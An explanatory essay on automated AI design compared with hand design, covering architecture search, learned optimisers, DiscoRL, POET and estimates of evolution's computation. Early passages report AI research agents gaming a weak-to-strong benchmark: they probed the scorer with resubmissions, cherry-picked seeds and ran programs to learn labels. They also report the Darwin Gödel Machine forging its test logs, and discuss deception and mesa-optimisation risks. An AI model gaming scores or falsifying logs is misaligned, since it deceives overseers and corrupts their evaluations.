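An automated search seems to avoid these limits, because it needs only a score to keep a better design, and nobody has to understand why the design is better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested how well this works on a problem that is itself relevant here, supervising a stronger model.

They had a small language model label examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and used its imperfect labels to train a model with eight times as many weights. The aim was to make the larger model as good as it would have been with correct labels. They scored each method by

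(*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the small model's accuracy, *s* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from it, and *c* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. A score of 0 means that the larger model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

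The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to submit a set of answers twice with a single answer changed, then work out the correct label from which version scored higher. Another was to train with many random starting points, keep the luckiest result and use it to train the next model. On a programming task, where the larger model was supposed to learn from the small one which programs were correct, the agents ran the programs to find out. The researchers tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

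Some of the progress was real. The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, although another good one failed on programming. But when the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Scores on small models would have been a poor guide here, whether a person or an automated search was choosing the method.

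Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People could still understand the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. The team expects this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, and suggests training the agents to produce work that people can follow.

Automated search can find a design without anyone having to understand it, but people still have to judge work when they choose how to score it. Open-ended search has the same problem, because something must decide which new environments are worth keeping. If a language model decides, as Hughes and colleagues proposed, people have to trust its judgment, and language models are still poor judges of research proposals.

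The limits of human understanding give the generative route less of an advantage than they first seem to, because people on the manual route already improve networks they can't explain, and both routes need a trustworthy score. Hand designers have a small advantage because people close to the work sometimes notice a fault that the score doesn't reflect. OpenAI's testers noticed such a fault, but the company relied on the scores.

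### The price in safety

Clune thinks people may understand and control the results of the generative route less well, even if it is faster. Someone who builds a machine piece by piece should know more about what each piece learns and why, whereas an AI-GA would probably produce one very large black box. He questions how much this difference will matter, because hand-designed systems might be so inscrutable by then that a little more inscrutability would make no difference. In his view, safety depends on how well people understand powerful AI around the time they first produce it.

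He also thinks that a generated system is more likely to arrive suddenly, because an AI-GA is meant to be a runaway process. He writes that the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes up to find a new mind is far more conceivable on this route. He considered such an event unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but didn't rule out a large jump.

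Clune also worries about the AI's values. If researchers copied the competition that drove evolution on Earth, they might get an AI with violence, jealousy and deception built in, because those traits helped it survive in its simulated world. They might create such competition by accident, without noticing what their incentives encouraged, or deliberately, if it turned out to be faster. He also worries that the simulated creatures could suffer, as animals did throughout evolution, though he accepts that many people will dismiss this as fantasy.

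Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared Clune's plan with a danger called mesa-optimisation. Training rewards a system for its behaviour, and a system can behave well by having goals and planning how to reach them. Such a system contains an inner optimiser, whose goals may differ from those its makers intended even though they led to the same behaviour in training. Shah thought AI-GAs closely mirrored this, except that they are meant to produce a powerful inner optimiser. The manual route also carries this risk, since gradient descent could produce an inner optimiser in a hand-designed network.

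Shah's remarks appeared with a discussion in which one participant couldn't see how AI-GAs fitted any familiar account of AI turning out well. Another was pessimistic about the story as Clune tells it, but doubted that general AI would emerge abruptly from one huge computation. This participant thought the process would more likely keep producing slightly better learning algorithms. Eventually one would try to deceive people and fail, and people would then fix the problem, give up on the approach, or use it only for less capable systems.

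An AI system has arguably already made something like a first failed attempt at deception. The Darwin Gödel Machine forged its test logs, and Zhang and colleagues caught it because they had a record it couldn't change. But catching such attempts depends on people noticing them and on the early ones being clumsy. If staff read less of what their systems write, and weaker overseers rarely succeed in games about backdoors, catching one attempt gives little assurance that people will catch the next.

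The generative route now starts from language models, which makes some of Clune's fears less pressing. A system that has learned from human writing is less alien than one that evolved in a simulator, and Clune suggested in 2019 that using human data might help people and AI understand each other. People can also study a capable model before the loop begins, though that model could still have goals its makers didn't intend.

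In his essay on the risks of self-improving AI, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade, and gives three reasons for carrying on. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for all diseases and an end to material want, outweigh the dangers. He believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. He also thinks the methods can make AI safer, because open-ended search is good at finding surprising failures in a model, which people or the search can correct.

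The first reason supports building superintelligence, but it doesn't justify the route he considers more dangerous unless getting the benefits sooner is worth the extra risk. Inevitability is a better reason to work on safety than to found a company that may make the technology arrive sooner. Even if self-improving AI is coming anyway, a later arrival would give safety researchers more time to work.

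Some evidence supports the third reason. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced each of them and largely preserved the models' general ability. But the team chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its release tests did not measure sycophancy, so a search for safer models based on those tests would have had no way to identify it as a fault.

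## How automated design has fared against hand design

In 2019 Clune expected search to replace the hand design of architectures "in the years and decades to come". The record so far is uneven. Search produced better image classifiers than people had designed, and later a reinforcement-learning rule that beats hand-made ones on video games. But people designed the transformer and most of the other parts of current language models.

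### How architecture search works

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide an architecture search into three parts, one of which is the search space, the set of designs the program may consider. A whole network involves too many choices, so people usually decide beforehand how to stack copies of a small module, called a cell, and have the program design only the cell.

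The search method determines which designs to try. It can pick them at random, make small changes to good ones as evolution does, or train a second network to propose them.

The evaluation method estimates how good each design is. The earliest searches trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of GPU-days (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains most networks). Later searches stopped training weak candidates early, or let all the candidates share one set of weights, so that a whole search took about as much computation as training one network. These shortcuts sometimes rank the designs wrongly.

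### The image records of 2016 to 2019

Architecture search became a mainstream topic after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, came close to the best human designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their controller, a small recurrent network, wrote out the description of an image network one choice at a time. For each layer it picked the height, width and number of the filters, and it decided which earlier layers to take input from. The program then built the network, trained it, and measured its accuracy *R* on pictures it had not trained on. To improve the controller, the program moved the controller's weights in the direction

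(*R* − *b*) · ∇ log *P*

averaged over a batch of networks. *P* is the probability that the controller had given to the description, ∇ log *P* is the change in its weights that would raise this probability fastest, and *b* is a running average of earlier accuracies. A description that led to an unusually good network therefore became more likely, and one that led to a poor network became less likely.

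The controller tried 12,800 architectures on 800 GPUs. This took three to four weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), or roughly 50 years of work for one GPU. The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures. DenseNet, a hand-designed network, misclassified 3.74%, but a newer version misclassified 3.46%.

Zoph and Le also did some of the designing themselves. The network the controller designed had an error of 4.47%, which they reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided in advance where the network could have pooling layers, which shrink the picture.

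Evolutionary search then did better. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each round, their program drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, and usually made one random change to the copy, such as replacing a convolution with a pooling step. It then trained the new network, added it to the population and removed the oldest one. Removing the oldest instead of the worst probably helped because a network that had been lucky in training couldn't stay in the population and keep being copied.

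Real and colleagues ran a search that trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about a week. They enlarged the best design by hand and called it AmoebaNet-A. It correctly classified 82.8% of the pictures in ImageNet, a much larger collection than the one used in the search. The best hand-designed network in their comparison managed 81.5% and needed more computation per picture. They then enlarged AmoebaNet-A further, until they ran out of memory, and set a record of 83.9%.

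The 82.8% result is better evidence for search than the record, because the last 1.1 points came from making the network larger. The comparison also left out one strong hand design, Squeeze-and-Excite-Net, which had been tested on a different version of ImageNet. Still, designs found by search had overtaken hand-made ones, so Clune had good reason to cite results like these in 2019.

### Random search as a competitor

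The clever search methods looked less impressive once researchers compared them with a simple one. Li and Talwalkar had a program pick designs at random from the search space of DARTS, a leading method. It trained each design briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the process. It tried more than 300 designs in two GPU-days. Earlier papers on the same task had compared their methods with either one or eight random designs.

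The task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. The score was perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would carry the same uncertainty as the network's predictions, so lower is better.

| Network | Who or what chose the design | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's best network, 2016 | Reinforcement-learning search | 62.4 |
| LSTM with better regularisation | People | 57.3 |
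| Random search with early stopping | Chance | 56.4 |
| DARTS | Gradient-based search | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights | Chance | 55.5 |
| LSTM with a richer output layer | People | 54.4 |

In 2016 Zoph and Le's searched design beat every earlier network on this test by at least 3.6 points. Researchers then found better ways to train the LSTM, a hand-designed recurrent network from 1997, and it overtook Zoph and Le's design. With a richer output layer, also hand-designed, the LSTM beat every searched design in the table. That comparison may understate what searched designs can do, because Li and Talwalkar expected their own searched design to improve with the same output layer.

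If random picks do about as well as a sophisticated search, most of the credit for a good result belongs to the people who chose the options. Real and colleagues found that evolution beat random search, but their random search trained every design for the same amount of time instead of stopping weak ones early.

Results also depended partly on chance. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best search with different random numbers, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a larger difference than the one between DARTS and random search with early stopping. They also checked 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences, and none had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

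### What a search space leaves out

A search can't find a design outside its search space, however many designs the space contains. AmoebaNet-A has two kinds of cell, and each cell is made of five pairs of operations. Every operation comes from a list of eight, mostly convolutions and pooling. In the first pair, each operation can take its input from two places, in the second from three, and so on up to six. The number of ways to fill in one cell is

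(2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6)² · 8¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴

Together, the two cells have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible designs, including duplicates. None of them is a transformer, because attention multiplies some of the network's values by others, and the operations on the list can't do that.

Zoph and Le used a form of attention inside their controller to decide which layers to connect, but they did not let the controller use attention in the networks it designed. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, published the transformer, a hand-designed architecture based on attention. It became the standard architecture for language. In 2020 another Google team applied a nearly standard transformer to image recognition, the field where search had set its records, by cutting pictures into patches. With enough training data, the transformer matched the best convolutional networks.

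A wider search space can include designs that nobody has thought of, but good designs become much rarer in it. AutoML-Zero, which Real and other Google researchers published in 2020, widened the space almost as far as possible by building whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, such as adding vectors and multiplying matrices. Starting from empty programs, evolution arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. It later added refinements that researchers already used, such as averaging the weights over time. This is impressive given such a bare starting point, but the tasks were small and the search mostly rediscovered what people knew.

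### Searched and learned optimisers

Searches for a single part of the learning algorithm have come closer to practical use. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, used evolution to look for a better optimiser, starting from AdamW. They simplified the winning program and called the result Lion. Apart from a small pull towards zero, it moves each weight against the direction

sign(*βm* + (1 − *β*)*g*)

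where *g* is the latest gradient for that weight, *m* is a running average of earlier ones, and *β* sets how much the past counts. The sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount. Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Chen's team reported up to 2% better accuracy for transformers on ImageNet, and results similar to or better than Adam's on language.

A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a neural network that computes the changes to the weights. The largest attempt was Google's VeLO, which trained on thousands of machine learning tasks for over 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one TPU, Google's own AI chip, for more than 330 years. VeLO was supposed to handle new problems without tuning and outperform standard optimisers such as Adam.

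*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO on a standard set of optimiser benchmarks and found that it did have an important setting that people must tune for each problem. VeLO did not reliably find better solutions than its competitors, nor did it reduce the training error faster. A formula found by search, like Lion, at least takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect. VeLO had neither advantage, so it needed clearly better results to justify the compute it used.

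Neither Lion nor VeLO has displaced hand-made optimisers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi K3.

### The reinforcement-learning rule of 2025

The best result for automated design so far is in reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) acknowledged that nobody knew whether a search could replace the field's most basic concepts. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts to discover reinforcement learning algorithms with little built-in structure had still not succeeded. A team at Google DeepMind then published a learned rule called DiscoRL in *Nature*, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises how it works.

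A reinforcement-learning agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action it could take. In most hand-designed algorithms the agent also predicts its future reward, and equations define what the prediction means and how it should change the policy. DiscoRL replaces most of those equations with a second network, the meta-network. The agent produces its policy *π* and two extra lists of numbers, *y* and *z*, whose meaning nobody specifies. The meta-network reads a stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards, and produces a target for each output. The agent then changes its weights *θ* to reduce

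*D*(*π̂*, *π*) + *D*(*ŷ*, *y*) + *D*(*ẑ*, *z*)

where the hats mark the targets and *D* measures how far an output is from its target. A further term trains two predictions whose meaning people did specify, one of which is the value of each action.

The meta-network starts with random weights *η*, so its first targets are useless. To improve them, the outer loop trains many agents in different games, all with the same meta-network, and estimates how their total reward *J* depends on *η*:

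∇*J*(*η*) ≈ average of (∇_η *θ*)(∇_θ *J*)

The first factor is how a small change to the rule would have changed the agent's weights, and the second is how that change in the weights would have affected its reward. Calculating the first factor takes a lot of computation because it requires working backwards through a series of the agent's updates. This method applies gradient descent to the learning algorithm itself, which is Clune's second pillar.

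DeepMind produced two versions of the rule. The table's figures come from a summary of the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Games used to find the rule | 57 Atari games | Atari, ProcGen (games with generated levels) and DMLab-30 (3D worlds) |
| Agents training at once | 128 | 206 |
| Computation | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
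| Atari score | 13.86 | About the same |
| Some results on new games | Beat published methods on ProcGen; third place on a NetHack leaderboard | Human level on Crafter, a survival game; close to the best result on Sokoban, a puzzle game |

The Atari score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. Disco57 scored higher than any published hand-designed rule. By itself this is limited evidence, because the search had tuned Disco57 on the same 57 games. Its results on new games are more convincing, particularly in NetHack, a dungeon game that looks and plays nothing like Atari games. Disco103 did better than Disco57 on every other benchmark in the main comparison. The rule therefore improved when the search had more varied games to learn from, as we would expect from Clune's argument about computation and data.

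The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary experiments use. Few people could invent a better algorithm in three attempts, though most laboratories did not have access to the hardware. The finished rule is small, with 754,778 weights according to *disco-103*, an adaptation by the programmer Asystemoffields.

The meta-network also learned uses for *y* and *z* that no one had specified. These predictions tend to jump shortly before a large reward and contain information about how varied the agent's later actions will be. So DiscoRL did more than rediscover the usual predictions of reward, but people still chose the agent's architecture, the form of the loss, the procedure for improving the rule, and the games.

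Later tests by outside researchers had mixed results. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared Disco103 with hand-designed algorithms on small tasks. On a ball-catching task that never resets, Disco103 scored 0.939 and DeepMind's well-known DQN algorithm scored 0.769. On a tracking task, DQN scored 0.964 and Disco103 scored 0.731. When Luo reversed the controls midway through another catching game, Disco103 seemed to recover far better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both could store the same amount of past experience.

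In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested the learned rule Disco103 on cooperation between agents, which it had not been trained for. In a cooking game, agents trained with the hand-designed algorithm MAPPO did well with their usual partners but scored 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96. In a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after short training, but Disco103 was ahead after training eight times as long. The learned rule works well outside its original games, but it doesn't replace every hand-designed one.

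In some newer searches, a language model writes the learning rule as code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8% over the team's own version of SAC, a hand-designed algorithm, on 17 simulated control tasks. The gain was only 0.9% on one walking task. The score rose 363-fold on a pushing task, but SAC had learned almost nothing there, and the new rule's results varied greatly between runs.

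Restricted search spaces remain a problem. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), candidates could change the learning rule but had to keep the same optimiser and the same small network, with two layers of 256 units. This makes the comparison with hand-designed rules fair, but it also prevents the search from finding a rule and an architecture that work well only together.

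None of these results covers reinforcement learning for language models, which Luo notes relies on human-designed objectives like PPO and GRPO. A rule that learns from millions of steps in a video game might not suit a model that writes thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. DeepMind's team still thinks automated methods may eventually lead the design of such algorithms, and DiscoRL is good evidence that they can compete.

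### Where the efficiency gains came from

A few design choices have mattered far more than the rest, but a count of wins and losses treats them all as equally important. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured the gain from an improvement as the factor by which it reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given level of error.

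Researchers took a small modern transformer and swapped its newer parts for older ones. Most of the parts they tested, such as activation functions, normalisation and optimisers, gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, suggested a total gain of 21.7 times, but testing the changes together showed a gain of only 7.9 times because the benefits overlapped.

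The rest of the explanation is that some gains grow with scale. Suppose the reducible part of the error falls in proportion to *C*⁻ᵃ for an LSTM and *C*⁻ᵇ for a transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives

*f* ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

Gundlach and colleagues found that *b* was larger than *a*, so the fraction of computation the transformer saves keeps growing with size, rather than staying constant as it would if the two were equal. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023.

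| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and training data | 3.7 times |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

People made both of the largest improvements to language models, the transformer and the better balance between model size and training data that Hoffmann's team found with Chinchilla. A program could probably have found that balance too, since it amounts to choosing a ratio, but the transformer required an idea that the architecture searches of the time had excluded.

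The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might reduce it. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5, which may reflect better data and many small improvements that the study didn't count. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. But the transformer's share is so large that it would still rank first if the figures were moderately wrong.

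Automated search usually tests its candidates on small networks, so it would miss a design that starts out slightly worse than its rivals and overtakes them only at great size. The transformer would still have stood out in a small test because of its almost eightfold saving. A search could train every candidate at several sizes and compare how fast the error falls, but if three sizes take 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, each candidate needs 111 units instead of 1. Human researchers have the same difficulty, although they can sometimes give a reason for expecting a design to improve with size.

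*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Developers had more computation every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that made good use of it. In that case a search with a fixed amount of computation might find large gains of a different kind, which nobody has had much reason to look for. The same paper describes an extreme case in which an AI system's capability is

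min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used in training. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*. An automated search that found brilliant algorithms would have to wait for bigger computers before they were of any use.

### What the models of 2026 are made of

Current models show which designs found by automated search have lasted. The table lists the main contributions to two open models and to Flint, the small coding model that Recursive built with its Eureka Machine.

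| Model | From people | From search or AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Transformer layers with specialist sub-networks; Muon and AdamW; the penalty for long reasoning | Coding tasks and their tests |
| Kimi K3 | New architectural parts; a variant of Muon | Most of the work on making the low-level chip programs faster |
| Flint | The general layout | The network's width, its total size and the arrangement of its sub-networks |

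Other open models rely on hand-designed architectures. One is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose technical report is cited in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026). The model combines specialist sub-networks and transformer layers with Mamba, an alternative to attention that two researchers designed in 2023.

Search has contributed some smaller parts. Gundlach and colleagues count three components as standard in a modern transformer: rotary position encodings, a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, and an activation function called SwiGLU. People devised the first two. SwiGLU is a mixture, because it builds on a function called Swish,

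*x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

which Zoph, Le and Prajit Ramachandran found by automated search in 2017. Other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name, and it was a person, Noam Shazeer, who combined it with a gate to make SwiGLU. A later Google search, Primer, started from the transformer and found that squaring the output of a simple activation function helped. NVIDIA used that function in its Nemotron-4 models in 2024. Both discoveries are useful, but activation functions are among the parts for which Gundlach and colleagues measured only small gains.

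The tasks in DeepSeek's row are a bigger change, since the company attributes nearly all of its latest post-training gains to better tasks and environments. Automation has gone furthest in these models in generating environments, the pillar Clune thought hardest, although people still chose what the tasks are for. Architecture search has so far supplied two activation functions and some of the dimensions of a small model, despite starting decades earlier and holding the records Clune cited.

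## Can evolution's route be repeated at an affordable cost?

Evolution shows that a search can produce general intelligence, but it had a whole planet to work with and took about a billion years after the first nervous systems appeared. Unlike evolution, an AI-GA needs someone to supply worlds for its learners and the computation to run them. Researchers have made real progress on the worlds. Computation is the bigger obstacle for a search that starts from scratch, but a much smaller one for a search that starts from a language model.

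### How POET makes its own obstacle courses

A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so its task gets harder as it improves. But Clune points out that no amount of self-play at Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry, because the players' environment never changes. POET, the obstacle-course program he helped build at Uber, does change the environment.

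Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) on a simulated two-legged robot controlled by a network with about 2,800 weights. POET starts with one flat course and one network with random weights, then repeats three steps.

POET first makes new courses. A course can serve as a parent once its robot scores at least 200 on it, which generally means the robot can reach the end. POET copies such courses and alters their settings slightly, for example by making the tallest stumps 0.2 units taller or the widest gaps 0.4 units wider, until it has 512 candidates. It discards any candidate on which the robot scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to candidates unlike the courses it already has. It keeps at most 20 courses active, removing the oldest to make room for new ones.

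Then POET trains each robot on its own course. It makes *n* = 512 copies of the robot's weights *θ*, adds different random noise *ε*ᵢ to each copy, sends every copy over the course, and changes the weights by

*α*/(*nσ*) · Σ *E*(*θ* + *σε*ᵢ) *ε*ᵢ

*E* is the score, *σ* sets the size of the noise, and *α* sets the size of the step. The weights move towards the changes that scored well.

The last step is transfer. Every so often, POET tests each robot on the other courses. If a robot does better on a course than the one currently paired with it, POET replaces the current robot with a copy of the better one.

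Transfer between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to move on bent knees. POET put small stumps on a copy of that course, and the robot there kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright robot back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. Without this transfer, the kneeling robot reached only 309 after 3,000 rounds of training and never stood up.

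Each of the three full runs included about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident, and roughly half succeeded. Wang and colleagues then ran POET three times without transfer. None of these runs solved a course in the hardest class, which combines wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground, whereas all three full runs solved at least one.

Training directly on hard courses failed too. On three courses that POET had solved with scores above 230, the same training method never scored above 40 when it started from random weights. The robots learned to stop in front of a big obstacle because falling carried a 100-point penalty and standing still carried none. A curriculum that led in small steps from flat ground to the target course did better but could not reach the harder targets. This is good evidence for Stanley and Lehman's claim that the intermediate steps to a difficult goal often don't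 resemble it. The comparison slightly favors POET, though, because the curriculum got only as much training as POET had used on the target's own line of ancestors. POET had also trained robots on its other courses, and some of those robots could transfer into that line.

A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. With up to 25,200 rounds, 20 courses per round and 512 attempts per course, there were at most 258 million attempts, so each took about a second of one core's time. The network needs only about 11 million FLOP for a complete attempt, which a core can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. Nearly all the time must have gone on simulating the course and on overheads, so even a simple world of hills, gaps and stumps seems to have taken far more computation to run than the learner.

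### Larger worlds

POET could vary only the five kinds of setting its makers had given it. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. It used a small network to generate the terrain, so courses could take almost any shape, but the robot's only task was still to walk across them.

DeepMind's XLand offered much more variety. It is a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules of the game, often with several players. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the training program kept adjusting the mix of tasks to the agents' current abilities, and each generation of agents learned partly by copying the best agent from the previous one. The final agents coped with a wide range of games that DeepMind had kept out of training. They failed completely on only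 a small percentage of those games, which people could not do either.

DeepMind's AdA (2023) trained in a later version of XLand and could work out an unfamiliar task there within a few tries, about as quickly as people did. Its weights stayed fixed while it did so, which makes it an example of the learned learning algorithm that Clune wanted from his second pillar. But AdA's training also ran out of novelty after about a month, presumably because XLand, though large, has a fixed set of objects and rules.

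Clune had wanted to remove such limits. He calls a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express every possible learning environment, and he proposed using a neural network as the generator because a suitable network can in principle produce any data. In an early test, a generator network learned to make training pictures for a second network, which then had to recognise real handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from the generated pictures than from real examples, although the generated pictures were unrecognisable to people. Clune admits that a space containing every possible environment may be far too big to search.

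Language models have made such a search more practical. In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system from Clune's group and collaborators, a language model generates a task for a simulated robot and writes the program for it, including the reward and a test of success. A model also checks whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. The robots' skills were still modest, since they had to learn each task through ordinary reinforcement learning in a physics simulator.

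Google DeepMind's Genie models replace the hand-written simulator with a network that has learned from video to predict what a scene will look like after a given action, so an agent can move around in it. The third version makes a new world from a short text description and can keep it consistent for a few minutes. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports what it calls "the first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside such a universal world model. The agent, SIMA 2, attempted tasks in generated city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then trained on its attempts after a reward model based on Google's Gemini had scored them. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained.

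That last result matters most because it suggests that the agent learned something more general than the layout of a few shops. But the errands were short, Genie generated the worlds, and Gemini scored the results. If Genie gets some piece of physics wrong and Gemini's scoring doesn't catch the error, the agent will be rewarded for the mistake and learn it.

By 2026 the generated environments with the most obvious practical value were coding tasks such as DeepSeek's, rather than landscapes. These tasks are training environments in Clune's sense, with a state, a set of actions and a reward, and an agent that does well in them can do useful work on real software. Seven years after POET, automatic generation of environments clearly works, but nobody has shown that such a process can run for long without people and take a learner from random weights to anything like general intelligence.

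### Whether a simulated world can be rich enough

Rohin Shah, who compared AI-GAs with mesa-optimisation, also doubts that simulated worlds would be good enough. Evolution needed so much experience that an AI-GA would have to get most of its experience in simulation. Shah suspects that the real world's complexity was crucial to producing intelligence and will be very hard to simulate. He considers Neural MMO, an OpenAI game world in which many agents forage and fight, nowhere near complex enough.

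Richard Sutton, who now runs a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, objects to synthetic data more broadly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls its use "a big mistake". He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. On this view, a small program can only generate data about a world much simpler than the real one. Sutton's example is other people's thoughts, which matter to us and which no generator can supply.

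Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, you first have to find experts who know what the right data would look like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and kept fixing them whenever they differed from real roads. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

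Javed's point about experts is weaker now that DeepSeek's agents write and repair coding tasks that no person designed one by one. The objection also has much less force where the generated world is the real thing rather than a simulation. A proof checker doesn't approximate mathematics, and a program that passes its tests on a training machine will run the same way elsewhere. But every simulator of driving, patient care or negotiation leaves something out, and a learner can't discover what is missing from inside the simulator.

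Clune has two replies. One is that a general intelligence that grew up in simulated worlds would learn fast, so it could adapt to the real world, much as people whose ancestors never saw a car can learn to drive. This assumes that the simulated worlds were rich enough to produce a general learner, which Shah doubts.

The better reply is that the generator can draw on human data, by setting tasks such as classifying real photographs, imitating what people and animals do in online videos, or solving the problems in existing textbooks. The data then supplies the real world's complexity, so nobody has to simulate it. Language models, OMNI-EPIC and Genie all depend on human data in some way. Sutton would answer that the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than everything people have stored on it. He seems right that this limits how far such a system can go, but to reach human level,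 a system only needs to know roughly as much about the world as people do.

### What evolution spent

The best-known estimate of evolution's computation comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Evolution was one of six biological comparisons she used.

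Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the sum. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with around 300 neurons, and that about 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10,000 each. The period from the first animals with neurons to humans lasted about a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

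10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would make the total 3 × 10⁴¹. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses about worms.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They estimated that about 10²⁵ are alive at any time, most of them in insects. Simulating one neuron for a second could take from a few FLOP to more than 10¹⁰, depending on how much of its chemistry matters. They concluded that a computer would need to run at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. Over the year, that comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

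The bottom of this range looks too low. Multiplying the smallest listed inputs gives 10³⁴ FLOP per second, a thousand times the stated figure, and a total of about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. With that correction, Cotra's estimate is near the bottom of the range, and the top is ten orders of magnitude higher.

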